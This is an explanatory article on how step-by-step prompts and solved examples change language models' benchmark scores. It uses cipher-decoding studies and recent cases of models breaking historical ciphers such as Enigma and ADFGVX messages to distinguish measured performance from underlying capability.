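# Step-by-Step Prompts and Solved Examples: Why They Help Most Where a Language Model Already Half Succeeds

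## Prompts, solved examples and test scores: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The text a user gives it is called a prompt, and the continuation serves as a reply. To measure what a model can do, researchers give it problems with known answers and report the share it gets right. That share depends heavily on how they write the prompt. The same model may solve 10 per cent of a set of problems when the prompt contains only the question, and 60 per cent when it also contains a few solved examples or an instruction to work step by step. It is then unclear which score describes the model's ability.

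PaLM is a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Given only the questions, it scored 12.5 per cent on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school-level maths word problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored 56.9 per cent. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) lists both scores. The higher score is evidence of the model's ability, since nobody gets more than half of such a test right by luck. But the examples add information, so some of the skill may have come from the person who wrote them.

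### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or pieces of numbers. From all the text so far it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, often simply the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and a reply of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

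P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written. Once a model has written "15 − 9 = 6", it predicts the next token from text that contains the 6 and no longer has to work out the subtraction. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so a model that has written "15 − 9 = 7" continues from the 7.

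Written steps also let a model do more computation before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its stack of layers, so a reply that opens with the answer leaves little room for a long calculation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as extending the model's computation beyond its layers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can produce 1854 at once, as the tokens 185 and 4, or first write that 1856 minus 2 equals 1854. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought (CoT). Prompting a model to answer without writing any reasoning first is called direct answering.

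### Four ways to pose one problem

Until about 2020, the usual way to make a language model do a particular task was fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could often do a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. They called a prompt with an instruction and no examples zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several (typically 10 to 100) few-shot. A solved example in a prompt is called an exemplar. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or only recognises one from its training, and much of the later disagreement about solved examples stems from that question.

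A prompt can use exemplars, step-by-step reasoning, both or neither. The table shows these four combinations for one problem: a shop has 15 lamps, sells 9 and receives 4 more, so how many does it have? The last column gives the scores that Kojima and colleagues measured on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 family, using eight exemplars in the few-shot rows.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | A correct reply | GSM8K score (%) |
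|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answering | The lamp question, then "The answer is" | 10 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, direct answering | "A library has 8 maps and buys 3 packs of 2. How many maps? The answer is 14." Then the lamp question | The answer is 10. | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | The lamp question, then "Let's think step by step." | 15 lamps less 9 leaves 6. Adding 4 makes 10. The answer is 10. | 40.7 |
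| Few-shot CoT | The library question with its steps: "3 packs of 2 are 6 maps. 8 + 6 = 14. The answer is 14." Then the lamp question | 15 − 9 = 6. 6 + 4 = 10. The answer is 10. | 48.7 |

The gain from a prompting method is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a researcher adds it. Here, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 30.3 points, and eight exemplars without reasoning raised it by 5.2. The model scored the same with two exemplars without reasoning as with eight, so the number of exemplars was not limiting its accuracy.

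### Where the two step-by-step methods came from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made few-shot CoT widely known. The Google team wrote out eight word problems with their solutions by hand and placed the same eight before every question in four maths benchmarks. The baseline was ordinary few-shot prompts, which gave only questions and final answers. On GSM8K, adding the written steps raised PaLM's accuracy from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent.

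The team also tested why the steps helped. In one variant, the examples led the model to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, instead of reasoning. In another, the reasoning came after the answer. Both scored about the same as the baseline. To do better, the model therefore had to write meaningful steps before its answer, since extra tokens or a reminder of relevant knowledge were not enough.

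The gains were uneven. The exemplars raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points but raised that of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, by only 0.3, from 4.1 to 4.4. On single-step problems, where GPT-3 already scored 90.9 per cent, the steps lowered its score by about two points. Wei and colleagues attributed failures like UL2's to model size, because smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that threshold has since fallen as developers have learned to fine-tune smaller models for CoT.

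Wei and colleagues concluded from the large gains that standard prompting gives only "a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". When a model fails at a problem, it may only be because nobody has found the right prompt yet. In their own work, two co-authors tried and failed to write exemplars that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a set that let the model do it perfectly.

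The argument is weaker where the exemplars contain most of the solution. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this about their letter and coin puzzles, which they called toy tasks because the exemplars already laid out the full procedure. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that a model that had learned a procedure from its exemplars should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same type. On block-stacking puzzles, they mostly saw no such transfer.

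Zero-shot CoT partly escapes this objection, because its prompt contains no worked solution. Kojima and colleagues introduced it four months after Wei and colleagues' paper. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second is all the text so far plus a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplies the answer. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. So a prompt with no information about the task can uncover a large amount of skill. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the phrase makes step-by-step text the likely continuation, and ordinary next-word prediction then produces the steps. The exact wording still mattered, as the shorter "Let's think" reached only 57.5 per cent, losing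 about a third of the gain.

### Models that reason without a prompt for it

In 2022 a researcher could compare a model's performance with and without written steps simply by changing the prompt. By 2024 this had become harder. Sprague and colleagues noted that year that chat models such as Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default on reasoning problems, so to get a direct-answer baseline they had to instruct the models to answer immediately and then check that the answer came early in the output.

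Reasoning models produce long chains of thought without being told to, because their developers train them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a passage added after R1 appeared, explains that the first version, R1-Zero, learned from automatic rewards for correct answers and proper format, with no human-written reasoning to copy. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final model on some conversational reasoning examples before reinforcement learning.

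Commercial reasoning models often hide their chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide, its current models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" on a problem. Users pay for these tokens but cannot read them. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons.

For such a model, "adding CoT" by prompt means little, because the model already produces a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hurt. Worked examples have also become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found the traditional CoT exemplars largely ineffective on the open models of its day. The nearest equivalent of the 2022 experiment is to switch the reasoning off and on, which only some models allow in late 2026.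 OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as accepting an effort level of "none". OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not accept that setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a request to disable thinking returns an error, and that at medium effort and above Fable 5.2 still thought first when a line in the prompt asked for a direct answer.

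On these models researchers can compare low reasoning effort with high, but this doesn't measure the same gain as Wei and colleagues' comparison of no reasoning with some. When reasoning is switched off, on models that allow it, asking for steps seems to help again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises users who set effort to "none" to encourage the model to outline its steps before answering.

### Performance and capability

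The opening question combines performance and capability, which researchers try to distinguish. Performance is the score a model gets on a particular test, with a particular prompt and scoring rule. Capability is the underlying ability that helps to produce that score and ought to predict scores on other tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that if a tester replaces half the easy problems with hard ones, the performance score falls, but a proper estimate of capability should stay the same. Capability is harder to estimate because the tester must know how ability and difficulty combine to produce a score.

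Capability elicitation means finding the prompts, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance. It matters most when a model fails, because the model may lack the ability or may have it but have received the wrong prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists telling these two cases apart as an open problem. It also raises the concern that a highly optimised elicitation method may itself add some of the ability the model then shows.

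Asking a model to reason does not always raise its score. In a test of spatial reasoning from text, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent at one level of difficulty and lowered Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 points at the same level. The paper treats each change as a result for one model with one prompt template, which is the safest reading of any single gain.

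### How the scoring rule enters

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every character is correct. It suits short numerical answers but is harsh on longer ones. If a model decodes a secret message as "meet me at moon" when the original reads "meet me at noon", it scores zero. Partial credit, which might count the share of correct letters, would give it 11 out of 12. But partial credit can overstate a model's ability. "Meet me in June" still scores 6 out of 12, and a model could produce it by decoding two words and guessing a likely ending.

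Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to wrong answers on GSM8K, and judged 46 per cent of them almost correct, with only an arithmetic slip or one missing step. Exact match gives these the same score as the rest, which had gone badly wrong. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning benchmarks may hide where the reasoning failed if they report only final-answer accuracy.

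Before scoring an answer, a program has to find it in the output, and this step alone can create or erase a gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues scored direct answering at 12.7 per cent with one closing phrase and at 54.3 per cent with another. Guessing would give about 50, so the low figure almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong form. Zero-shot CoT appears to gain 42 points over that low figure, but it scores two points below direct answering when both use the other phrase. Hidden reasoning tokens also count towards the limit on output length, and OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer, which an automatic scorer would mark as a failure.

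Step-by-step instructions and solved examples have helped a great deal with ciphers that a model could already partly decode, and hardly at all with those it could not. But a very low starting score does not rule out a large gain. Kojima and colleagues asked a model to join the last letters of four words, which it almost never did correctly when answering directly, and its score rose sharply when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

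## Cipher benchmarks: what solved examples added at each level of difficulty

Ciphers are convenient for studying prompts because a researcher can encrypt one text in many ways, from very simple to practically unbreakable, and a program can check each answer against the original. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 this way. One compared a prompt with solved examples to one without. The other gave every model solved examples, then reran most of the models with the cipher's rule in the prompt.

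### Nine ciphers, with and without exemplars

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 English texts with nine methods each. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, so "the" becomes "wkh". Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Morse code turns letters into dots and dashes, and the Bacon cipher turns each letter into a group of five As and Bs. The rail fence cipher reorders the letters by writing the text in a zigzag across three lines and then copying out one line after another. Vigenère shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, and Playfair encrypts letters two at a time with a keyed grid. RSA and AES are modern methods that protect internet traffic.

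The study ran six models with two prompts. The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions and the encrypted text. The few-shot prompt added nine solved examples, one for each cipher. Each example gave an encrypted text, the name of its cipher and the decoded text, but no decoding steps.

The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, with the zero-shot score before the arrow and the score with nine exemplars after it. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini are OpenAI models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an Anthropic model, all from 2024.

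| Cipher | Difficulty label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | Easy | 98 → 99 | 66 → 90 | 41 → 58 |
| Atbash | Easy | 92 → 90 | 12 → 17 | 18 → 28 |
| Morse | Easy | 96 → 95 | 81 → 86 | 42 → 56 |
| Bacon | Easy | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rail fence | Medium | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Playfair | Medium | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Vigenère | Medium | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
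| RSA | Hard | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| AES | Hard | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The other three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two from the French company Mistral, never scored above 14 per cent on any cipher.

Testing six models on nine ciphers gives 54 starting scores. The few-shot prompt raised the six scores between 12 and 81 per cent by 12.5 points on average. It barely changed the three scores above 90 per cent, all of them Claude's, and raised the 45 scores below 10 per cent by less than one point on average. So the gains came mainly where a model could already read part of the cipher, but the evidence is thin because all six middling scores belong to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Percentage points also understate changes near zero. The largest rise among the low scores was Mistral Large's on Caesar, from 1 to 8 per cent. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, that is a bigger increase than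 GPT-4o's from 66 to 90 per cent.

The gain depended on how hard the cipher was for the particular model, and the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" predicted little. Maskey and colleagues based the labels on features of the cipher, such as the number of possible keys. Bacon has only one possible key, yet no model could read it. The ciphers that were easy for GPT-4o were also quite different from those that were easy for Claude. On Atbash, GPT-4o scored 12 and Claude scored 92.

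GPT-4o gained 24 points on Caesar and 5 on Atbash from a solved example, though both ciphers replace each letter with a fixed partner. The Caesar example probably reminded GPT-4o of a rule it knew, because a shift of three places is common in the text that models train on and Atbash is rarer. Maskey and colleagues offer this explanation, but they also read the Caesar gain as a sign that GPT-4o learned the letter substitution from a single example. That seems too strong, because GPT-4o already decoded two thirds of the Caesar texts with no example. The Caesar example was also more informative, since "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" shows all 26 letters and the Atbash example showed 19.

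OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, reached 88 per cent on Atbash with nine exemplars, while GPT-4o reached 17 per cent with the same nine. Maskey and colleagues ran o4-mini only with exemplars, so their results don't show how much the exemplars helped it. The gap suggests that a model that reasons at length could use information that GPT-4o could not.

### What partial credit adds

Exact-match scores miss improvement in decodings that get closer to the original without becoming perfect. Maskey and colleagues therefore also scored outputs by normalised Levenshtein similarity. This takes the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1, so identical texts score 1. With solved examples, GPT-4o's similarity on Atbash rose from 0.51 to 0.66, while its exact-match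 score rose by only five points.

Maskey and colleagues scored random filler text as if it were a model's answer, and it got 0.18 to 0.19 on every cipher, so the scale's practical minimum is about 0.18. Most scores on Bacon, Playfair, RSA and AES were near that level with either prompt, so the zeros there were not near misses. Claude did a little better on the rail fence cipher, at 0.28 without solved examples and 0.33 with them, and may have recovered some words.

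A high similarity score can also come from guessing. Gemini decoded "Success is the sum of small efforts" as "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". A model that had worked out the substitution would probably have got the first word too, so Gemini may have recognised the saying. GPT-4o's exact-match score was 8 per cent on Shakespeare's lines and 24 per cent on ordinary text, but its similarity score was 0.34 on both. Shakespeare's unusual wording probably made the parts it hadn't decoded harder to guess.

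### Two prompts that differed in more than the exemplars

Maskey and colleagues describe both prompts as using chain of thought, but the two prompts in their appendix are worded differently. In the zero-shot prompt, they asked for a step-by-step analysis, with an explanation of each step and several attempts if the first one failed. In the few-shot prompt, they dropped all of this, asked for a decryption and the name of the method, and added a list of the nine possible ciphers.

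The two columns of scores therefore do not isolate the effect of the solved examples, because the few-shot prompt also added a list of cipher names and dropped the request for written steps. Dropping the request may have lowered some few-shot scores, in which case the examples helped more than the table suggests. The list may have raised some scores, since the zero-shot prompt mentioned Caesar, Vigenère, Playfair, RSA and AES but not Atbash, Morse, Bacon or the rail fence. These effects cannot be separated using the published figures, nor can the contribution of chain of thought be measured from the table.

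Maskey and colleagues also used the same outputs to score how well each model identified the cipher. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it names a cipher with what share of that cipher's texts it identifies. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.66. The list of names matters most for this result, because choosing from nine names is easier than naming a cipher unprompted. Part of the rise probably has nothing to do with the solved texts.

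Naming the cipher more accurately did not lead to better decoding. Claude's average exact-match score across the nine ciphers was 32 per cent with both prompts. Gemini's F1 score for naming the cipher more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.46, but the model still decoded about 1 per cent of the texts.

### Why some scores stayed at zero

Maskey and colleagues explain many of the failures by the length of encrypted text in tokens. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, needs few tokens for common words but many for unfamiliar strings. With GPT-4's tokeniser, they counted an average of 96 tokens per text in plain English, 238 in Caesar, 661 in Morse, 760 in Bacon and 1,309 in RSA. Length alone cannot explain the failures, however, because Playfair and rail fence texts were slightly shorter than Caesar texts and scored zero, while GPT-4o decoded 81 per cent of the much longer Morse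 texts. Maskey and colleagues add that Morse appears often in training data and Bacon seldom does. That fits the scores, but they did not vary length and familiarity separately.

They also limited each output to 1,536 tokens. Copying an average Bacon text in groups of five, with the decoded letter beside each group, would use at least half of that limit, and copying an average RSA text once would use 85 per cent. A careful method could therefore fail on such ciphers because it ran out of tokens. If the limit also covered o4-mini's hidden reasoning, that may partly explain its score of zero on Bacon.

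The zeros for the two "hard" ciphers mean different things. A random 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and there is no known practical way to decrypt the text without the right one. Even the recent attack in Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling and does not affect systems in use. Any honest method should score zero on AES, so we learn nothing about a model from that score.

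RSA is hard to break when its public number n is hundreds of digits long. Maskey and colleagues used n = 3233, which is easy to factor by hand into 53 × 61. They also encrypted one character at a time with the same key throughout, which reduced the cipher to a simple code where every "e" became 1313 and every space 1992. The exemplar in the few-shot prompt gave the numbers for 18 of the 26 lower-case letters, so a person could decode most of a new text by looking them up. The models did not use the exemplar this way, and none got more than 1 per cent of the texts right.

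### What three exemplars left unsolved

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encrypted 262 texts that imitate private records, such as passport details and bank transactions, with each of nine ciphers. Every prompt contained three solved examples in the cipher under test and an instruction to think step by step. They left out a zero-shot condition because they expected models without examples to try every cipher they knew until one gave readable text. CipherBank therefore measures how difficult the ciphers remained with solved examples, but not how much the examples helped.

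Li and colleagues mention 18 models in their text but list results for 16. The highest average was 45.14 per cent, from a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Maskey and colleagues used. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 followed with 40.59 per cent, then DeepSeek-R1 with 25.91 per cent. Eleven of the 16 models scored under 10 per cent.

The models almost completely failed on the Vigenère cipher, where o1 had the best score at 7.25 per cent, even though the keyword could be worked out from the solved examples. The first example encrypts "Name" as "Ncxe". The first three letters move by 0, 2 and 11 places, which gives the keyword ACL, and the same three shifts repeat through the whole text.

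### Telling the model the rule

Li and colleagues then added a description of each cipher's rule to the prompt and reran 15 of the models, leaving out o1. R1's average rose by 31.81 points and Claude's by 5.30. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same problems, and they seem to have. The sample prompts contain the same exemplars and the same text to decode in both conditions, and Li and colleagues mention no smaller sample. Some of R1's percentages in the second run do not match a whole number of the 262 texts, so a few outputs may be missing, but that could hardly explain R1's gain.

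Claude led R1 by 19 points with exemplars alone, but R1 led by 7 when the rule was added. The table lists the scores in per cent, with exemplars only before the arrow and exemplars plus the rule after it. It includes the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for comparison.

| Cipher | How it works | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Shifts letters 13 places | 83.2 → 92.8 | 73.3 → 88.4 | 26.5 → 45.4 |
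| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 75.2 → 82.1 | 58.8 → 86.5 | 7.0 → 42.0 |
| Polybius | Writes letters as grid coordinates | 72.9 → 78.2 | 44.3 → 72.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by a keyword | 1.9 → 2.5 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 63.9 → 79.4 | 10.7 → 47.0 | 15.3 → 53.6 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters | 6.9 → 9.7 | 0.4 → 75.0 | 0.8 → 8.0 |
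| DualAvgCode | Writes each letter as its two neighbours | 5.0 → 2.5 | 24.1 → 73.2 | 0.3 → 3.8 |
| ParityShift | Moves letters one place up or down | 58.2 → 62.0 | 13.0 → 74.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| WordShift | Rotates the characters within each word | 39.1 → 44.9 | 8.4 → 1.5 | 6.1 → 9.5 |
| Average | | 45.1 → 50.4 | 25.9 → 57.7 | 6.4 → 18.2 |

R1's score on SwapPairs rose from almost zero to 75 per cent with help. This is the clearest exception to the idea that help works only where a model already half succeeds. As with the last-letter puzzles of Kojima and colleagues, a score near zero did not mean that the model lacked the ability.

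To decode from examples, a model must find the rule and then apply it without error. If it finds the rule with probability f and then applies it correctly to a whole text with probability e, it scores f × e. Stating the rule in the prompt brings f close to 1 and leaves e unchanged. On SwapPairs, R1's e was about 0.75, so its score of 0.4 per cent came almost entirely from not finding the rule. Claude reached only 9.7 per cent even with the rule stated, which suggests it had trouble applying it. This account is rough, since stating the rule may also make a model apply it more carefully, but it explains how two models with low scores on the same cipher could benefit so differently from the same help.

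A hint can also fail to help, or even lower scores. For Vigenère, Li and colleagues described the method but not the keyword, so the models still had to find it, and no score passed 3 per cent. Their hint for WordShift wrongly described a Caesar cipher within each word. WordShift moves the first three characters of each word to its end and leaves the letters unchanged. R1's score fell from 8.4 to 1.5 per cent, as one would expect if it followed the hint.

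Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models benefit from such guidance and chat models mostly do not. GPT-4o, a chat model, gained 11.8 points and nearly tripled its average, with most of the gain on Rot13, Atbash and Reverse. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview gained half a point. R1's large gain may be particular to R1 rather than typical of reasoning models.

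### How much of a partial success is guesswork

If solved examples help models that can partly read a cipher, it matters which parts they can read. Li and colleagues noticed that models often replaced a word with a synonym, which decoding letter by letter would not produce. In one case, a model decoded "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" as "Learn, an American, inside on Los Angeles". It got the common words and the city right or nearly right, but not the unusual name.

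To test this, the researchers took the 40 texts that were easiest to predict and added misspellings and odd formatting, so that "Card Number" might become "Card Numbr". Claude's average on six ciphers fell from 59 to 25 per cent, R1's from 39 to 10 and o1-mini's from 24 to 6. The altered texts were often longer, but length probably does not explain Claude's drop, because its score had fallen by less than one point between the benchmark's short and long texts. Much of Claude's success apparently depended on predictable wording. Such a model can recover enough letters to guess the rest, and getting slightly more letters right could turn many near misses into exact matches.

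### Old messages that newer models have read

In August 2026, language models began to solve ciphers that people had failed to solve. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old, 64-number puzzle by Sir Thomas Urquhart within a day. Models solved several more ciphers in September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved most of those.

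*GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026), a blog post, describes how Astra decoded a German message of 27 November 1918. The cipher, ADFGVX, uses a 6 × 6 grid to turn each letter or digit into a pair of those six letters. The sender writes the pairs in rows under a keyword and transmits the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. Astra tried the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), which a published history dates from 9 December, and it also worked on this earlier message. The decoded message reported an English cruiser at Sevastopol. Astra then found the log of HMS Canterbury, which recorded the ship's arrival there on 24 November.

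Astra showed similar persistence in breaking a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account from Crypto Cellar Research, a site that collects such messages. According to that account, a user asked Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved ones. Astra picked a promising message and guessed from a related one that it contained the place name Rosenow twice. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program modelled on the Bombe, the wartime device that tested such guesses against possible settings, and found the key. Correio do Estado's *Parecia impossível desde 2005* reports that this took two days.

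Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke another Enigma message, 63 letters long, on 20 September, with more human help. Jack Willis, the codebreaker who used it, gave it specific guidance, including a clue based on the name of an officer who often signed such messages.

The best-known case is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and common letters have several signs each, so simply counting the most frequent signs doesn't break it. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, the engineer Carter Church gave Astra one prompt and one low-resolution image, and it produced the text six hours later. It had found a partial key on the web that nobody had connected with this letter, covering 33 of the 155 signs and about a third of the text. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* adds that it worked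 out the rest with its own simulated-annealing program. This kind of program makes small random changes to a trial key and keeps those that make the output look more like language, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, said in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* that AI had solved most of them between mid-September and October. He expects some to remain unsolved for years because too little related material survives.

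The zeros that the 2025 benchmarks recorded for ciphers such as Bacon and the rail fence are out of date because of these solutions. A model that can write a working Enigma simulator can also write the few lines of code needed to decrypt either one. Zero is still the right score for AES, however.

GPT-4o and Astra are different models and worked under different conditions, so the change from 2025 to 2026 is not an elicitation gap, which is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. GPT-4o had 1,536 tokens and no tools, while Astra had hours or days, web access and the ability to run programs, which did much of the searching. In most of these cases Astra also found its own hints, such as a keyword in a book or a partial key online, and the CipherBank experiment showed how much one missing piece of information can help. A researcher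 would have to give GPT-4o the same time and tools to measure its elicitation gap. Finding out how much of Astra's success came from the time and tools would require limiting it to a short answer without tools.

The historical cases are also a selected sample. People publish the messages that a model solved, and Astra chose its Enigma message from the unsolved ones because it looked promising. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with the benchmark scores.

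## Shift ciphers under controlled conditions: what makes step-by-step decoding succeed or fail

The cipher benchmarks varied the cipher, the prompt and the text together, so it is hard to tell why a score rose. With a shift cipher, a researcher can change one feature of the problem at a time.

To decode FDW with a shift of three, count back three letters from each one. From F the count goes E, D, C. From D it goes C, B, A, and from W it goes V, U, T. The message is CAT. In numbers, with a = 0 and z = 25, the rule for a shift of n is

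plain letter = (encrypted letter − n) mod 26

where "mod 26" means that a count that runs off the start of the alphabet continues from z. Going back n places ends on the same letter as going forward 26 − n places, so a shift of 25 needs 25 steps back or just one forward. The smallest number of steps per letter is min(n, 26 − n), which peaks at 13.

This number measures how difficult a shift is, and it does not depend on how familiar the shift is. Online forums use rot-13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers, and tutorials on codes favour rot-1 and rot-3, so these shifts appear in training data far more often than the other 22. Rot-13 is therefore both the most familiar shift and the one that needs the most steps, whereas in most other tasks the common problems are also the easy ones. The researcher can also choose any string of letters as the answer, from an everyday word to nonsense, without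 changing the decoding rule.

### Direct answers: GPT-4 could read three shifts out of 25

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used shift ciphers to test whether language models do better on common tasks and probable answers, even where probability should not matter. They expected this because models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. They encrypted 100 news sentences with each of the 25 shifts, told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it one solved example and asked for the answer directly.

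GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the sentences in rot-1, 76 per cent in rot-3 and about half in rot-13. It scored under 3 per cent on every other shift, including 2 per cent on rot-2. Familiarity can explain this pattern, but the size of the shift cannot. In C4, a large collection of web text, the three shifts GPT-4 could decode are the three most common, and rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so the failures did not come from an inability to identify the letters inside its tokens.

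To test the effect of the answer's probability, they kept the cipher at rot-13 and changed the sentences. One set contained the original news sentences. In another they swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and in a third they also shuffled the word order. GPT-4's score fell from 51 per cent on the original sentences to 13 per cent on the shuffled ones. McCoy and colleagues explain the fall with Bayes' rule:

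P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

If a model had learned rot-13 exactly, only one text could have produced a given ciphertext, and P(text), the general likelihood of that text, would not affect its answer. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly is left with several possible texts, and P(text) shifts its answer towards the most likely one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated these probabilities, not that it does so.

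GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. When a sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In rot-10, which it could hardly decode, it turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

McCoy and colleagues also tried prompts that asked GPT-4 to write out its steps. These prompts raised its decoding scores, but it still scored higher on rot-13 than on neighbouring shifts, and higher on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-2. Writing out steps seemed to lower its scores on encrypting sentences.

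### One set of words, four prompts

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied the written steps in more detail in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They used single seven-letter strings, each made of exactly two GPT-4 tokens, so that differences in length could not affect the result. They used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to estimate how probable each string was as a word, then sorted the strings by this estimate into five bins of 150. The most probable bin contained words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each bin at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 problems per prompt.

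Every prompt stated the rule and the shift and included one solved example. The table shows the rot-13 example, in which "fgnl" decodes to "stay".

| Prompt | What the solved example showed | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The encrypted word and the answer | About 0 per cent on most shifts |
| Text-CoT | One line for each letter: f → s, g → t, n → a, l → y | 32 per cent on average |
| Math-CoT | A number for each letter, then arithmetic: f is 5, (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18, which is s | Better than Text-CoT |
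| Number-CoT | Numbers only: 5, 6, 13, 11 becomes 18, 19, 0, 24 | Nearly 100 per cent |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 appeared unable to decode most shift ciphers. Prompting it to work letter by letter raised many of those scores from about zero. This is consistent with the idea that prompts help most where a model already half succeeds, because GPT-4 did half succeed at the individual letters. A model that gets each letter right four times in five will get all seven right only about one time in five, and even that partial skill did not show when GPT-4 answered directly.

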